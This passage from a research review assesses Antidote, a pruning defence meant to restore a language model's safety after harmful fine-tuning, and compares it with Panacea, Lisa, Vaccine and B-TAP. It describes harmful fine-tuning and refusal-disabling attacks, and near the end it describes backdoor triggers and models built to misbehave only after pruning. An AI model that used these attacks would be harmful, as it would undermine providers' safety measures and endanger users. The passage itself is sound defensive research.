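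The sentiment experiment gave similar results with other models. Antidote lowered the harmful score by 15.5 points on Mistral 7B and 21.5 on Gemma 7B, compared with 14.8 on Llama 2 7B. Huang and colleagues suggest that Antidote works better on stronger models, but three models are too few to establish that. On Mistral, Lisa's harmful score was almost the same as Antidote's, at 65.3 against 64.8.

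Because Antidote doesn't change the first two stages, a provider can combine it with defences used in those stages. The table shows results averaged over harmful ratios of 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Combination | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote alone | 63.4 | 92.7 |
| Vaccine, then Antidote | 61.0 | 92.9 |
| Lisa, then Antidote | 61.2 | 92.0 |
| Vaccine, Lisa, then Antidote | 62.7 | 92.7 |

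Huang and colleagues recommend combining Antidote with Vaccine and advise against combining it with Lisa, but the evidence for this is weak. The best and worst combinations differ by less than two points, the paper reports no measure of variation between runs, and using all three defences did worse than using either pair. The results do show that Antidote still works when another defence has been used first.

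### Panacea's tests

Huang later worked with Yibo Wang and others on a rival to Antidote called *Panacea* (Wang et al., 2025). They began by adding random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model. More noise lowered the harmful score further but also destroyed what the model had learned, and accuracy was 0.7% at the highest of four noise levels. Since random noise can lower the harmful score, a repair may not need to locate harmful weights at all. The results led Wang and colleagues to look for a better change to the weights than a random one.

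Panacea searches for that change during fine-tuning, by maximising

λ [ h(w + ε) − h(w) ] − g(w), over w and over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here w is the set of weights, ε is a change to them of total size at most ρ, h is the loss on the provider's harmful dataset and g is the loss on the customer's data. At each step, the algorithm finds the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest and sets ε to a step of length ρ in that direction. It then updates w to lower the customer's loss and to make ε raise the harmful loss by more, with λ setting the balance between the two. When training ends, the provider adds the latest ε to the weights.

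Nearly all of Panacea's reduction in the harmful score comes from its last step, which adds a calculated change. On the mathematics task with a tenth of the data harmful, the harmful score was 45.8 with no defense, 44.3 with Panacea without the last step, and 20.1 with the full method. Adding twice the calculated change lowered the harmful score to 8.3 and accuracy from 16.7% to 15.1%. Adding five times the change lowered the harmful score to 2.1 and accuracy to 6.3%.

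Wang and colleagues class Panacea as a post-fine-tuning defence, but unlike Antidote, it is not designed to work regardless of the fine-tuning settings. It replaces the customer's ordinary training procedure, so a provider can't use it to repair a model after ordinary fine-tuning. It also raised fine-tuning time from 0.17 to 0.42 hours, because each step needs two extra gradient calculations.

Their comparison is a useful second test of Antidote because the conditions were milder. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 mathematics examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the default in the Antidote paper. They also took their alignment data from the RepNoise version of BeaverTails, and their undefended model was much safer to begin with.

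| Method | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 |
| Booster | 4.6 | 21.0 | 42.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 39.6 | 17.3 |
| RepNoise | 2.7 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 15.3 |
| Vaccine | 2.3 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 55.2 | 27.8 | 13.6 |
| Panacea | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
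| Antidote | 2.3 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 22.3 | 16.3 |

In the Antidote manuscript, 5% of harmful data did almost as much damage as 50%, so the experiment could not show how well the repair works as damage grows. Here the undefended model's harmful score rises steadily with the share of harmful data, and the repaired model's score rises too, from 14.0 at 5% to 35.3 at 20%. The repaired model's safety therefore depends on what happened during fine-tuning. But Antidote cut the harmful score by a fairly constant proportion, between 41% and 49%, at each of the four ratios that included harmful data, with no loss of average accuracy.

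Panacea's lead over Antidote is small, almost disappears at 20%, and may be partly due to tuning. Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster, but for Antidote they list only a "dense ratio" of 0.01, with no search. If this is the mask ratio, they removed 1% of the weights, compared with 5% in the manuscript's mathematics experiments. Vaccine did far better here than in the Antidote manuscript, where it gave no protection against contaminated data. The fine-tuning was gentler here, and Vaccine's simulated shift had a size of 20 instead of 2.

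Antidote did less well on other tasks when a tenth of the data was harmful. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the harmful score only from 23.1 to 19.4, while the quality score fell from 46.2 to 33.0. Panacea did better on both, with a harmful score of 18.7 and a quality score of 48.1. The test had only 105 prompts, so the size of Antidote's drop in quality is uncertain, but it is much larger than the 1.4 points reported in the manuscript.

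Wang and colleagues also started from chat models that their developers had already made safe, which is closer to what a real provider would do. Averaged over models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families, the harmful score was 43.5 after fine-tuning with no defense, 44.5 with Safe LoRA, 30.5 with Antidote and 23.7 with Panacea. With Antidote, the models' average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, almost entirely because of a 7.9-point drop on Qwen2.

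Panacea also has limits. When half of the customer's data was harmful, its harmful score was 65.5. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues drew the attack data and the provider's harmful examples from different collections. Panacea lowered the harmful score from 74.6 to 11.7 when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 84.8 to 41.7 at 10%. They did not run Antidote in that test.

### A less favourable result on Llama 3

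Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested Antidote on Llama 3 8B, again with 1,000 mathematics examples. Their own method takes a model that has not yet had safety training and fine-tunes it on safety data and the customer's data together. A separate safety-trained "teacher" model removes harmful examples and supplies refusals for the model to imitate.

Antidote hardly changed the average harmful score, which was 36.4 against 36.8 with no defence. It made the model less safe when the fine-tuning data was clean (4.5 against 2.2) or 10% harmful (21.4 against 16.2), and slightly safer when the data was 30% or 50% harmful. Lisa, another defence, averaged 20.4. Judged by this experiment alone, the repair does not carry over to a new model and set-up.

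Other results in the same paper are more favorable to Antidote, though they don't all agree. For the default setting, with a tenth of the data harmful, a second table lists Antidote's harmful score as 12.9 instead of 21.4, with a spread between runs of plus or minus 7.6. In that table, Antidote lowered the score from 63.2 to 37.1 when the customer supplied 2,500 examples, though the spread was 15.4. It also lowered the score from 41.7 to 23.2 on sentiment data and from 26.1 to 5.9 on Gemma 2 9B. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the harmful score from 23.7 to 8.7, but the quality score also fell, from 32.7 to 14.7, which supports the concern about open-ended tasks.

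The accuracy figures are also puzzling. The model treated with Antidote solved 45.1% of the mathematics problems on average, compared with 39.3% for the undefended model, even though Antidote only deletes weights from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues found a similar result on Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy rose from 50.3% to 61.0%. Pruning might have removed some overfitting, or the Antidote runs might have started from a differently trained model.

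Ham and colleagues also report an average harmful score of 1.2 for a version of Antidote marked with an asterisk. For this version, they first removed harmful examples from the customer's data with LLaMAGuard3-8B, a moderation model they had fine-tuned on BeaverTails and ordinary instructions. The filter also lowered the undefended baseline to 1.7, so pruning contributed only half a point. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails too, which made them easier for the filter to detect. After filtering, Antidote had almost nothing left to repair on the two classification tasks, yet accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% on sentiment and from 78.8% to 63.3% on news sorting.

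## Are the removed weights the harmful ones?

In the published abstract, Huang and colleagues say that pruning removes "the harmful weights that are responsible for the generation of harmful content". The manuscript calls these weights harmful parameters. This explanation assumes that harmful answers depend on a particular set of weights, that the Wanda score finds that set, and that setting those weights to zero restores safety without much other damage.

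The experiments on different tasks and settings mostly test whether Antidote restores safety. Pruning usually lowers the harmful score, but it reduces accuracy slightly on sentiment labelling and more on mathematics. These results don't establish that the removed weights were the harmful ones, because pruning can also lower the harmful score by disrupting the model more generally. If Antidote removes a specific mechanism, choosing the weights more precisely should improve safety and do less damage to accuracy, whereas if it mostly disrupts the model, gains in safety will continue to come with lost accuracy.

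### Harmful embedding drift after pruning

The most direct evidence for the paper's explanation is harmful embedding drift, which also motivated Vaccine. Huang and colleagues measure it here by embedding the alignment dataset with both the aligned model and the finished model, then taking the overall size of the difference.

Antidote and the undefended baseline share the same first two stages, so any difference in drift between them must come from pruning. Drift was much lower after pruning and stayed low at high learning rates and after many epochs, while it grew with the other defences. Huang and colleagues conclude that deleting the harmful parameters recovers alignment knowledge still present in the model.

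The drift result shows that pruning moves the model's embeddings back towards those of the aligned model, but not that the choice of weights matters. If the mask covers only the adaptor trained on the customer's data, deleting the whole adaptor would reduce the drift to zero, because the adaptor is the only difference between the aligned model and the fine-tuned one. Deleting a large part of it by almost any rule would probably reduce the drift too. If the mask covers the full model, pruning also deletes weights that the aligned model depends on, so lower drift would be more impressive. It is unclear from the manuscript which weights the mask covers, so the result is hard to interpret.

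Huang and colleagues also print each model's answer to a question about what to steal from General Dynamics, a defence contractor. The undefended model and the models with the four earlier defences all suggested something to steal. The Antidote model answered that there was nothing to steal, because the company's products are sensitive and classified. So a pruned model can give a coherent, harmless answer rather than broken text. This is one chosen example, though, and under the same default settings the moderation model still flagged 64.6% of Antidote's answers.

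### Scoring without harmful data

Two of the paper's experiments count against the premise that the score finds harmful weights. In one, the researchers replaced the realignment dataset with the customer's data, either as uploaded or without the harmful examples. The table gives harmful scores by the share of harmful data in fine-tuning.

| Data used for scoring | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average |
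|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment dataset | 63.1 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 67.35 |
| Customer's data as uploaded | 63.3 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 68.03 |
| Customer's data, harmful examples removed | 63.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 68.48 |

Scoring weights on entirely benign data worked almost as well as scoring them on the realignment dataset of harmful text, though Huang and colleagues conclude that this dataset is necessary. In the main experiment, the undefended baseline had an average harmful score of 78.8 over the same four ratios. Compared with that baseline, scoring on harmful text lowered the harmful score by 11.5 points and scoring on benign text lowered it by 10.3, about 90% as much.

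That comparison is approximate because the settings seem to differ from those of the main experiment. With 20% harmful data, Antidote scored 68.8 here, compared with 64.6 in the main experiment. A lower mask ratio could explain the difference, since removing 5% of the weights gave 68.7 in the mask-ratio test. Changing the mask ratio would not affect the undefended baseline.

The advantage of harmful data over benign data is also small compared with the likely error. With 1,000 test requests, each harmful score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of requests alone. Harmful data did better at all four ratios, so a slight real advantage is plausible, but the manuscript reports no repeated runs.

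The other experiment varied the number of harmful examples used for scoring. With no examples, the Wanda score is just the size of the weight, so Antidote deletes the largest weights. This gave a harmful score of 72.1. Five examples lowered it to 70.6, ten to 70.3 and 1,000 to 69.3, while 5,000 gave 69.4.

The undefended model scored 79.4 under the default settings. If that baseline applies here, deleting the largest weights achieved 7.3 points of the 10.1-point improvement from pruning with 1,000 harmful examples. Even the remaining 2.8 points may have little to do with harm. Any text shows which inputs to a layer tend to be large, and the benign-data result suggests that ordinary text provides most of the useful information. This is to be expected, because the score can rank the same weight highest on both harmful and benign text, as in the worked example.

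However, both experiments report only harmful scores, not accuracy. The benign data came from the customer's own task, so deleting the weights that score highest on it may have reduced accuracy on that task more than deleting the weights that score highest on harmful data. Choosing weights with harmful examples could therefore be useful mainly for preserving accuracy.

### What a random-pruning control would show

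A simpler explanation is that Antidote deletes large, heavily used weights and so disrupts whatever the model has learned, including how to give harmful answers. This might damage a one-word sentiment label less than a detailed harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found that random noise also lowers the harmful score but worsens performance on the customer's task, which fits this explanation. The manuscript's AlpacaEval result fits less well, because those answers are also open-ended, yet their quality fell by only 1.4 points. Later tests found much larger losses on the same task.

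The usual way to distinguish between the two explanations is to delete the same share of weights at random. The 2024 manuscript doesn't include this control, and the abstract of the ICML version doesn't mention one.

A fairer control than simple random pruning would delete random weights that match Antidote's in size and in number per layer, and the two methods would be compared at equal accuracy. Without size matching, most of the randomly chosen weights would be small, so deleting them might do little, and Antidote would look better merely because it deletes large ones. If the matched random deletion lowered the harmful score as much as Antidote, there would be no reason to think that Antidote finds harmful parameters. If Antidote lowered it more, its use of activations would be contributing to the result. Running Antidote with benign data to score the weights, again at equal accuracy,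 would then show how much of that contribution was specific to harm.

### Better evidence that such weights exist

Later work gives stronger support to the premise that harmful answers depend on particular weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pruning method called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). It builds on a 2024 study led by Boyi Wei, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, which looked for weights that support safe behaviour and found that they made up less than 3% of the model. Like that study, B-TAP excludes weights needed for ordinary work, but it looks for weights that support harmful answers.

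B-TAP gives each weight the score

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight's value and L is the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −I(w). If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −2, the score is −1, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 1. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so the weight was contributing to it. A positive score means that the weight was making the harmful answer less likely.

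Orgad and colleagues averaged this score over 412 harmful requests, each paired with an answer from a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled. They selected the weights with the most negative scores. They then scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign, and excluded any that ranked near the top. They set the remaining selected weights to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

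They tested the pruned models on new harmful requests, using a classifier that rates each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. In one of the hardest tests, which disabled the model's refusals and started its answer with a few compliant words, pruning lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.67 to 0.35. Under an attack that combined translated requests with role-play instructions, pruning lowered the score of each of three models by more than 99%, from starting scores between 0.15 and 0.34. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% after pruning. Across the wider set of benchmarks, the largest losses were in following instructions.

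Unlike the Antidote manuscript, this study includes a random control. Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights matched to the selected ones in size and in number per component of each layer. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably. This control is fairly weak, because deleting so few random weights would rarely affect a large model. For a stronger control, they deleted the weights that ranked just below the selected ones. This also lowered harmfulness, but by less than deleting the selected weights did, and the gap was wider under stronger attacks. The score therefore does help identify which weights matter most.

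Deleting weights selected using one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, deleting weights found with malware requests made the models less able to write hate speech or give instructions for physical harm. Antidote needs something like this to be true, because the provider's harmful examples may not cover the kind of harm in the customer's data.

The removed weights also affect some ordinary behaviour. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often apologised first.

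The evidence also does not show that the selected weights are the only ones responsible. Orgad and colleagues claim only that harmful answering needs these weights, not that they produce it alone. They also disabled refusals in Llama in two ways, with B-TAP's score and with the 2024 study's method, and the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Since deleting either set disabled refusals, a successful deletion does not identify a unique set of responsible weights.

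### Why this evidence transfers only partly to Antidote

B-TAP supports the general idea behind Antidote, but the two methods differ in ways that affect each premise.

| | Antidote | B-TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Weight size times input size | Weight times the derivative of the harmful loss |
| Separates support for harmful answers from suppression | No | Yes |
| Excludes weights needed for ordinary tasks | No | Yes |
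| Share deleted | Usually 5% or 10% | About 0.0005% to 0.001% |
| When pruning happens | After the customer's fine-tuning | Before any further fine-tuning |

The sign of the score matters. When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted weights with strongly positive scores, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%. The Wanda score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish weights that produce harmful answers from weights that prevent them. Antidote may delete both kinds, which could be one reason so many harmful answers remain after pruning.

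If Antidote removes 10% of the weights, that share is also around 10,000 times larger than B-TAP's. Such a broad cut could include the weights that B-TAP would select, but it would also include a great many others, so its success is weak evidence that the score identifies anything specific.

The type of safety training matters too. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmfulness without losing more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. Under attacks that supplied the start of a compliant answer, harmfulness fell by 92.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but by 47.5% for the version without instruction or safety training. Qwen models at the same stage of training showed strong separation between harmfulness and trivia accuracy, but they already refused some requests, so they may have seen safety data.

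The most relevant comparison follows OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals, started the model's answers with compliant text and allowed pruning to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. The comparison cannot show whether this kind of training caused the change or the model just needed more training.

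Huang and colleagues used only supervised safety training on their test models. The OLMo results suggest that harmful answering is still closely tied to ordinary abilities at that stage. The models were also fairly small. Among the Qwen models, Orgad and colleagues found no useful separation at 1.5 billion weights and a substantial loss of ordinary ability at seven billion, with much better results at 14 and 32 billion. So the premise that harmful weights are separate is probably weakest for the kind of model Huang and colleagues tested Antidote on.

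Another difference is that Antidote prunes after harmful fine-tuning, whereas Orgad and colleagues pruned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning their pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answering, though some of the restored answers had the form of a harmful response without its useful details. Pruning protected better against fine-tuning on harmless data. After that fine-tuning, the pruned Llama scored 0.036 for harmfulness, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned version, but pruning lowered the largest Qwen model's score only from 0.224 to 0.153.

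Antidote avoids relearning because the provider prunes the model as the last step before deploying it. But harmful fine-tuning may change which weights support harmful answers, and Orgad and colleagues did not use B-TAP to repair a model after such fine-tuning. A direct test would prune a harmfully fine-tuned model using B-TAP's score or the Wanda score, then compare the results at the same accuracy.

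Which weights are harmful also depends on the kind of bad behaviour. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Deleting weights chosen for emergent misalignment reduced it, but deleting the weights for answering harmful requests helped only occasionally. A realignment dataset of harmful requests might therefore miss damage from fine-tuning on a customer's bad medical or financial advice.

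### Hidden triggers and customers who expect pruning

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a model misbehave only when it appears in a request. Antidote was not built for this attack. The provider's harmful examples would not normally contain the trigger, so the weights behind it may not score highly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely works against attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training.

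A more capable attacker might plan for the pruning. *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, from October 2025, showed that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless until someone else prunes it. That attacker controls the model's weights, whereas a fine-tuning customer controls only the data, so the result does not show that a customer could defeat Antidote. Huang and colleagues did not test this possibility in the 2024 manuscript, since they did not adapt the customer's harmful examples to the pruning that would follow.
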